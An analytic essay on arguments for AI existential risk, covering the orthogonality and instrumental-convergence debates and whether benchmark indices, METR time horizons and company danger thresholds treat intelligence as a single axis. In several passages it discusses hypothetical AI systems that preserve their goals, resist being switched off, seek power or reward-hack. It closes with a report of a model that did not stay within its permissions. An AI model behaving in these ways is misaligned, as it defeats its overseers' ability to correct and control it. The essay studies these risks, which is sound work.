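The objection that the 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites is close to Fodor's but has only two meanings. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the risk argument to two premises:

- **The singularity claim:** people may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
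- **The orthogonality thesis:** any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They think the singularity claim is true of general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the orthogonality thesis is true of a different kind, instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a given end. They also doubt that intelligence or goals have only one dimension, but their objection doesn't rely on that doubt.

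They compare the two kinds to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep deciding what the problem is, and may realise that it is better to lose a battle to win the war. Today's chess programs are like the soldier. They play far better than we do but pose no threat, because they can't consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to look beyond the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if somebody switches it off.

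Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program. Risk writers expect it to conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances of winning, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can reach the first conclusion would not also reach the second, and they call the line between the two arbitrary. They conclude that the argument fails if no single kind of intelligence is both general enough to threaten us and instrumental enough to ignore ethics. They add that a purely instrumental AI could still do very significant damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe.

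Müller and Cannon argue that even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, what is true of the instrumental kind need not be true of a generally intelligent system. By analogy, perhaps any level of skill at arithmetic can go with any political opinion. Economists are good at arithmetic, but it doesn't follow that an economist could hold any political opinion, because something else in an economist's training might rule some out. Similarly, the ability to reflect on goals might rule out some goals that means-ends reasoning would permit.

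The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within a few months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, and thinks it sometimes would. But he thinks it would rarely change them, because it would judge any new goal by the goals it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would judge the change by the number of paperclips, and changing its goal would usually mean fewer of them.

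In exceptional cases, an AI may have reason to give up its goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems and threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser unless it changes its goal. In return for the change, the more powerful AI offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The paperclip maximiser agrees because this would lead to more paperclips than refusing.

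Häggström then considers the statement that killing all humans has "negative utility", which Müller and Cannon list among the thoughts that AlphaGo+++ supposedly can't have. He says that if the phrase means fewer wins at Go, the statement is false when everything else is equal, and a more intelligent program is less likely to believe something false. One of the two authors started an online discussion, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, and explains there that "utility" meant pleasure and pain. Häggström allows that the program could understand such a statement and see that it is true, yet still have no reason to care. A reader in the discussion likewise says that an agent can consider a proposition without being moved by it.

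This seems to answer the complaint about an arbitrary line. The risk argument requires a distinction between knowing and caring, and it is compatible with AlphaGo+++ having every thought on the list. Another reader in the discussion mentions AIXI-tl, a version of the ideal agent AIXI that a large enough computer could run. AIXI-tl would presumably see that being switched off stops it from winning, but it always pursues whatever reward its designers specify. Müller and Cannon agree with a reply that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all. But in that case AIXI-tl might go beyond the game without ever reflecting on its goals, which is the combination they find doubtful. AIXI-tl would need far too much computing power for anyone to build, so it shows only that the combination is coherent.

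Häggström's reply depends on the system having a definite final goal that it consults when it reflects, and he admits to "a bit of circularity" here. People often have conflicting desires and no clear rule for choosing between them, and an AI system might be like that too. Such a system could change a lot as it reflected, though not necessarily for the better. A reader in the online discussion imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent, and sees no reason why either would change sides.

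In a footnote, Häggström calls intelligence "a multidimensional phenomenon" and defines an increase in it as dominance over the agent's earlier self. He can therefore defend the risk argument against Müller and Cannon without assuming that intelligence is a single axis.

### If there are moral truths

Häggström takes more seriously the possibility that a superintelligence would discover how it ought to behave. This would guarantee good behaviour only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

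Each part of this view has substantial support among specialists in metaethics. Dung reports in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that about 65 percent of the specialists who answered a 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements motivate the people who make them. If the two views were independent, about 27 percent would accept or lean towards both. The true figure is probably lower because, according to Dung, realists are more likely to reject internalism.

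Dung argues that even both views together wouldn't protect us. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics but never feel any urge to behave well. Strict internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say the professor is only using moral words, not making genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same about a machine that announced that killing was wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, so internalism doesn't rule out such a machine.

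The morally right outcome might not be good for humans anyway. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it. Häggström doubts the Tall Order but gives it some probability, and concludes that it reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. For example, someone who would otherwise put the risk at 10 percent should lower it to 8 percent if they think there is a one-in-five chance that the Tall Order is true and would save us.

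### What one definition leaves open

A risk writer can use one meaning of intelligence throughout: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of situations. A system with enough of this ability could take account of the world outside a chess game, and the definition doesn't specify its goals. If the system had a definite final goal, it would usually have a reason to keep that goal. The argument is then consistent, but its premises still need evidence about which systems people will build and what goals those systems will have.

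Dung says that a critic of the orthogonality thesis has to show that a system needs particular goals to have or learn certain abilities. Current methods offer some evidence that it doesn't. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward and train a system to collect as much of it as possible, and the same methods work for many different rewards. Some systems that play video games have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended, so a system can be very competent at something pointless. But Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world problems using any reward they chose.

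Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to notice what matters ethically may be closely connected with learning to notice what matters at all. Railton cites research on cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, it might be difficult to remove a system's moral sensitivity without also damaging its ability to solve problems. Dung replies that moral ability still wouldn't guarantee moral motivation.

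Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, claims that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with knowledge from the text they learn from. He argues that an intelligence without such values would face the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant among an enormous number of possibilities. But relevance can depend on a goal unrelated to human welfare. A fraudster, for instance, needs to know which facts will help deceive a victim.

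Heylighen also says that language models get their goals from users' prompts. If so, the same model could use the same abilities to raise money for a hospital or to steal from one, unless its training led it to refuse. This is roughly what we would expect if the orthogonality thesis were true. His point about values is more useful as evidence about which goals are likely than about which are possible. If training on human text usually makes systems care about what people care about, then we can infer little about the goals real systems will have from the enormous variety of possible goals.

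Even a system with goals that conflict with ours may not try to take control. Bostrom's 2012 paper addresses this with the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with many different final goals would have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats this as a separate premise from orthogonality and reports that nobody has yet found a satisfactory formal argument for the general claim that power is such a goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of the thesis don't establish a version strong enough for the risk argument. For example, a system that manages a warehouse might do its job slightly better with more computing power, but it doesn't follow that its best plan is to seize a data centre.

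## Do today's forecasts and safety thresholds rely on a single number?

Bostrom drew his takeoff graph without units or data. Forecasters now have thousands of test results, which they often reduce to one line that rises over time. The two best-known lines come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines an AI model's results on dozens of tests into one score, and from METR, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete. A critic could reasonably say that these measurements again put intelligence on a single axis.

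### How the Epoch index works

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, publishes its index because a benchmark, or standard set of tasks, can't be used to compare the best models once they get nearly every task right. Developers then move to harder benchmarks, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few tests in common. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and links old tests to new ones through the models that took both.

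The formula comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where the symbols have these meanings:

- C is the model's capability, which is its score on the index.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which is higher if the benchmark separates models of similar capability more sharply.

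Epoch estimates all of these numbers together, using only the benchmark scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| Model's score on the index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
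| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI fixes the scale of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026, its page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra listed a score of 167. Epoch AI says a score means nothing by itself, but the scale is "linear", so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The index is therefore a quantity, which is the most demanding of the five meanings of "single axis".

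But the equal distances come from the formula, and other distances would fit the data just as well. On each benchmark, the formula makes a ten-point rise multiply the ratio of marks gained to marks lost by a fixed factor, about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. Like the second examiner, a second institute could replace every C with e^C and every D with e^D, and adjust the formula to match. The new formula would predict exactly the same test scores, but steady progress on Epoch's scale would be exponential growth on the new one. Epoch partly accepts this, warning that other things we care about needn't be linear in its units. When it launched the index, a five-point gain went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

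The formula also assumes more than that models can be ranked. It assumes that a model with a higher C than another has a higher expected score on every benchmark. This can be roughly true of AI models and still fail badly when people are included. Most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA nearly impossible, while many AI models have had the opposite pattern. Fitting the puzzle scores would require people to have a higher C than these models, and fitting the science scores would require them to have a lower one, so a single C for each cannot fit both.

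Epoch says that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills, so a model might score 155 overall and 160 in mathematics. Epoch warns that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes the models look more capable than they are.

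### METR's time horizon

METR's measure uses an easily understood unit, human working time. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 percent. A model with a four-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person four hours.

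In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May it had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR would need longer tasks to tell whether the best models have kept to the trend since then.

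Because the horizon is measured in time, doubling it has a definite meaning. A model with an eight-hour horizon can do tasks twice as long as those a model with a four-hour horizon can do, at the same success rate.

A single time horizon can't describe how a model's success rate changes with task length. In November 2025, METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 80 percent reliability, OpenAI's model had the longer horizon, at 32 minutes to Claude's 27. The margins of error were wide, especially for the 50 percent figures, so the exact order is uncertain. But if the estimates are right, neither model is ahead at both reliability levels, even on METR's own tasks.

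Which horizon matters depends on the consequences of failure. If a programmer can check the answer in a minute, a model that succeeds half the time is very useful. But a model that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time has only an 11 percent chance of completing ten steps in a row without a mistake. Among AI risks, a hacker who can keep trying is like the first case, and a plot that one slip would expose is like the second.

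### What forecasters take from the lines

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made one of the best-known forecasts by extending a trend line. He plotted "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. He placed human comparisons beside the line, with GPT-2 as roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary schooler and GPT-4 as a smart high-schooler. He expected another jump of about the same size by 2027 and called it "strikingly plausible" that models would then be able to do the work of an AI researcher.

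The line measures a definite quantity, effective compute, but its labels place the models on a single ladder of intelligence marked with school grades. GPT-2 could write a fluent paragraph, which no preschooler can do, yet it understood much less than a preschooler does about what happens when you drop a cup. The forecast needs the labels because effective compute doesn't measure research skill. It therefore depends on the assumption that the step from a high-schooler to a researcher is about as long as the step from a preschooler to a high-schooler. The inference from the village idiot and Einstein to fast progress has the same gap.

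Aschenbrenner also argued that automated researchers could then compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. That part of his argument depends on AI systems being able to do one job, which we can test directly, rather than on the school grades.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a different threshold in *AI 2027*, their April 2025 scenario. An important milestone is the "superhuman coder", a system that can do the programming work of the best engineer at an AI company, only faster and more cheaply. They define it by the job it can do rather than by a level of intelligence. In one estimate of when it would arrive, they extended the trend in METR's time horizon. In another, they started from the date when they expected models to master a set of research-engineering tasks, then added time for the gaps between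 those tasks and real work, such as large codebases and slow feedback.

In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a co-author put the doubling time of the horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, after 13 months, and 2,000 hours, about a year of work, after 28. So the date when a superhuman coder arrives depends on how long a horizon it needs, which the trend doesn't show. If models also manage only a tenth of their measured horizon on messier real projects, the superhuman coder arrives another 13 months later.

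*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper by Anson Ho and colleagues behind the Epoch index, offers its method as a way to detect the kind of rapid acceleration that the AI 2027 forecasters think automated research could cause. An acceleration on the index would be good evidence that something had changed. But a steady pace on Epoch's index would look like acceleration on the second institute's exponential scale, so it would be better to look for a sudden break in the trend, which would show up on both.

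These forecasts use a single line mostly to set dates. Without it, the forecasters could still say what a superhuman coder would make possible, but they would have to estimate a separate date for each ability or show that the abilities they care about rise together.

### Do the scores rise together?

A single factor usually accounts for more of the variation in scores among AI models than among people, for whom it typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks in different subjects correlated nearly as strongly as benchmarks in the same subject.

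Researchers have looked for a common factor in AI models' test scores. In an early study, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) examined hundreds of models on twelve tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used a small group of well-known models released up to 2025. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and included four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used the same leaderboard. The table gives the share of the variation in scores that the largest factor or component explains.

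| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |

Zhu counts a model more than once if it appears at different reasoning settings. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first component accounts for almost 70 percent of the variation, although up to three components were larger than chance would produce. It accounts for only about half in Epoch AI's own analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers benchmarks created since 2023 and estimates missing scores.

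So a single number summarises the published scores quite well. This is evidence that abilities correlate, the third of the five meanings, and critics of the single axis should take it seriously. It is weaker evidence for anything beyond that, because the number of factors found depends heavily on the data and the rule for counting them. Zhu mentions one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to the choice of tests and models, and points out that psychologists took decades to assemble a set of tests that covered human abilities reasonably well.

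Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested the single axis more directly. They compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 open models and six benchmarks. They rejected both the structure with a single general factor and the one in which every benchmark measured a separate ability. They preferred a structure with a strong general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark.

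The smaller factors affect the ranking. The leaderboard's order agreed fairly well with an order based on the general factor alone, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1 percent was also in the top 1 percent on the general factor. The single number was least reliable for the most capable models, which are the ones that people who worry about AI are mostly interested in.

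Zhu also hid a model's score on one benchmark and predicted it from the other eleven. For the economic benchmarks, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the hidden ones, and three factors accounted for 81 percent. The economic benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had set in advance, so the results of the two tests seem to conflict on whether one number is enough. The gain from three factors disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, though these fitted the data worse. A single number gives a good first estimate of a model's ability at paid work, and a profile may give a slightly better estimate.

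### Why a common factor might appear

As with people, a strong common factor doesn't have to come from one underlying ability. The simplest alternative is that newer models are better at most things because developers have worked on most things. Suppose two models from 2023 score (20, 30) and (30, 20) on tests of coding and persuasion, and two from 2025 score (70, 80) and (80, 70). The correlation between the tests across all four models is 0.92, even though within each year the model that is better at coding is worse at persuasion.

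METR has measured models from 2019 to late 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch warns about this effect in its comparison of benchmarks.

Removing the time trend lowers the first component's share from 90 to 77 percent in Krakauer's data, so most of the common factor remains. In Zhu's data, it lowers the first factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but with so few models the true fall could be anything from zero to about 33 points. Krakauer also reports that the first component's share was only 64 percent among models released after September 2024, when models trained to reason step by step began to appear. He takes this as a sign that the general factor is breaking up, but admits that the group's four models are far too few to support that claim.

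After removing the first component, Krakauer also finds that seven of the ten correlations between tests are negative. All five tests contribute about equally to that component, so once it is gone, a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. The remaining correlations must then average roughly −0.25, whatever the abilities are like. His average is −0.24, so the negative correlations don't show that models trade one skill against another. The pattern among the correlations is more informative, because competition mathematics and graduate-level science are still positively correlated, as are grade-school arithmetic and writing code. This suggests two groups of skills beneath the general factor.

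Model size is another explanation. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed many open models' scores on 19 sets of reasoning problems. The average correlation between the sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when he controlled for each model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. He argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. He makes the same criticism of Ruan and colleagues (2024), who used components of benchmark scores as a "capability space" to predict how models would do on new tasks. When Kearns applied their method to his own data, the first component always accounted for at least 73 percent of the variation, and it also tracked size.

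Hardy and colleagues agree that the general factor rises with size, but they think that increasing a model's size really does improve its ability across subjects. If so, size and general ability will be hard to separate in the data, and both will help predict how a model does on a new test. Kearns's point matters more if we want to know what developers could change about a model without making it larger. Hardy and colleagues found that models with a chat format were much better at the skill specific to following instructions, and seemed to be worse, though less consistently, at the one specific to a benchmark of "soft reasoning".

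Kearns's results also show how much the answer can depend on the scale used for scores. With raw scores, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation the problem sets shared. When he stretched the scale near 0 and 100 percent, he found three factors instead, accounting for 41, 37 and 14 percent, even before he added model size to the analysis. Zhu made a similar change to a different set of scores, and the first factor's share rose to 92 percent. We can't infer how many dimensions ability has directly from either result.

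The choice of benchmarks also matters. The list in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* is fairly varied, from trivia questions to freelance work, but every test on it must be one that developers can give to a language model and score automatically or cheaply. Zhu left out the only benchmark in his data that used images, because too few models had taken it. No set of this kind includes folding towels. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the 75 percent figure partly as a defect of current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

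### Two worlds that produce the same scores

Epoch offers two possible explanations for why one dimension accounts for so much. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on all of those abilities. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

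The second component in Epoch's data is higher for models that are good at long tasks with tools but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" and takes it as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. The component is only borderline statistically significant. Epoch sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, which they might not need if ability carried over by itself.

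In the two-ability model of an intelligence explosion, gains in programming carry over to strategy in the deep world but not in the contingent world, where the two abilities may have risen together for years because people worked on both. We therefore can't use a correlation of 0.9 between two benchmarks to predict what will happen when AI systems take over the research and aim it at whatever is easiest to improve.

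It matters less for a forecast in which people stay in charge. A company that has paid to improve fifty abilities can go on paying, and Epoch expects broad progress to continue as long as the investment does. Someone who fears that ordinary commercial competition will produce machines better than us at everything relevant can fully accept the contingent world, provided the investment lasts until those machines exist.

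### Abilities that come apart

Even when one factor accounts for 80 percent of the variation, a model can still be unexpectedly strong at some tasks and weak at others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes current systems' abilities as jagged because leading models solve very hard problems but fail at some that look simple.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems that would challenge research mathematicians. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve completely, it scored 62.7 percent with the standard software that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models. It scored 99.9 percent with software that let it manage its memory in a way OpenAI had designed. The lower score showed a surprising weakness, but a few changes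 to the software around the model removed it, so it is risky to rely on such a weakness for protection.

AI can also progress faster in some fields than in others. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that results on cyber tasks were ahead of the earlier trend. In September, the writer Ramez Naam looked at the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks and concluded that they were flat. The comparison is loose because different people chose these tests for different purposes. If it holds up, models are improving faster at breaking into computers than at research, and an average of the two would understate the first danger and overstate the second.

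### Thresholds for particular dangers

AI companies mostly don't use an overall score to decide on safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement separately, with "High" and "Critical" levels for each. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at that level. It limited access to Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, without having to decide whether the model was more intelligent than a person.

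Anthropic also assesses a model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons separately from its ability to do AI research. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the company said that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but judged that it hadn't crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. A score on the Epoch index would have helped little with either judgement, because two models with the same score can differ in the knowledge that a weapon requires.

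These rules rely on the weakest of the five claims, that a system passes a threshold in a particular ability. Each threshold still needs its own short scale, with levels such as "High" and "Critical" in a fixed order. But hacking combines several skills, including finding flaws, exploiting them and staying hidden. A model could be very good at finding flaws and very bad at staying hidden, and someone has to decide which level to assign it. That is easier than rating its intelligence in general, because the purpose is to work out what an attacker could do with the model.

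Testing one field at a time can miss dangerous combinations. System Y from the earlier example scored 90 for research, 90 for persuasion and 75 for planning. If a company sets its threshold at 95 in every field, Y stays below all of them, but it could carry out a plan that needed 85 for research, 85 for persuasion and 70 for planning. This is a reason to track general measures too, or to test whole plans as well as separate skills.

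Some laws use a single number. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. The common factor in benchmark scores gives this threshold some support, because larger models tend to be better at most things. A regulator can also measure computing power before anyone has tested the model. But the threshold is more useful for choosing which models to examine than for judging how dangerous they are. Computing power is a poor measure of any particular danger, since a small model trained on the right biological data might be more dangerous than a large one trained on novels.

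A model's behavior, as well as its ability, can hold up its release. In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.
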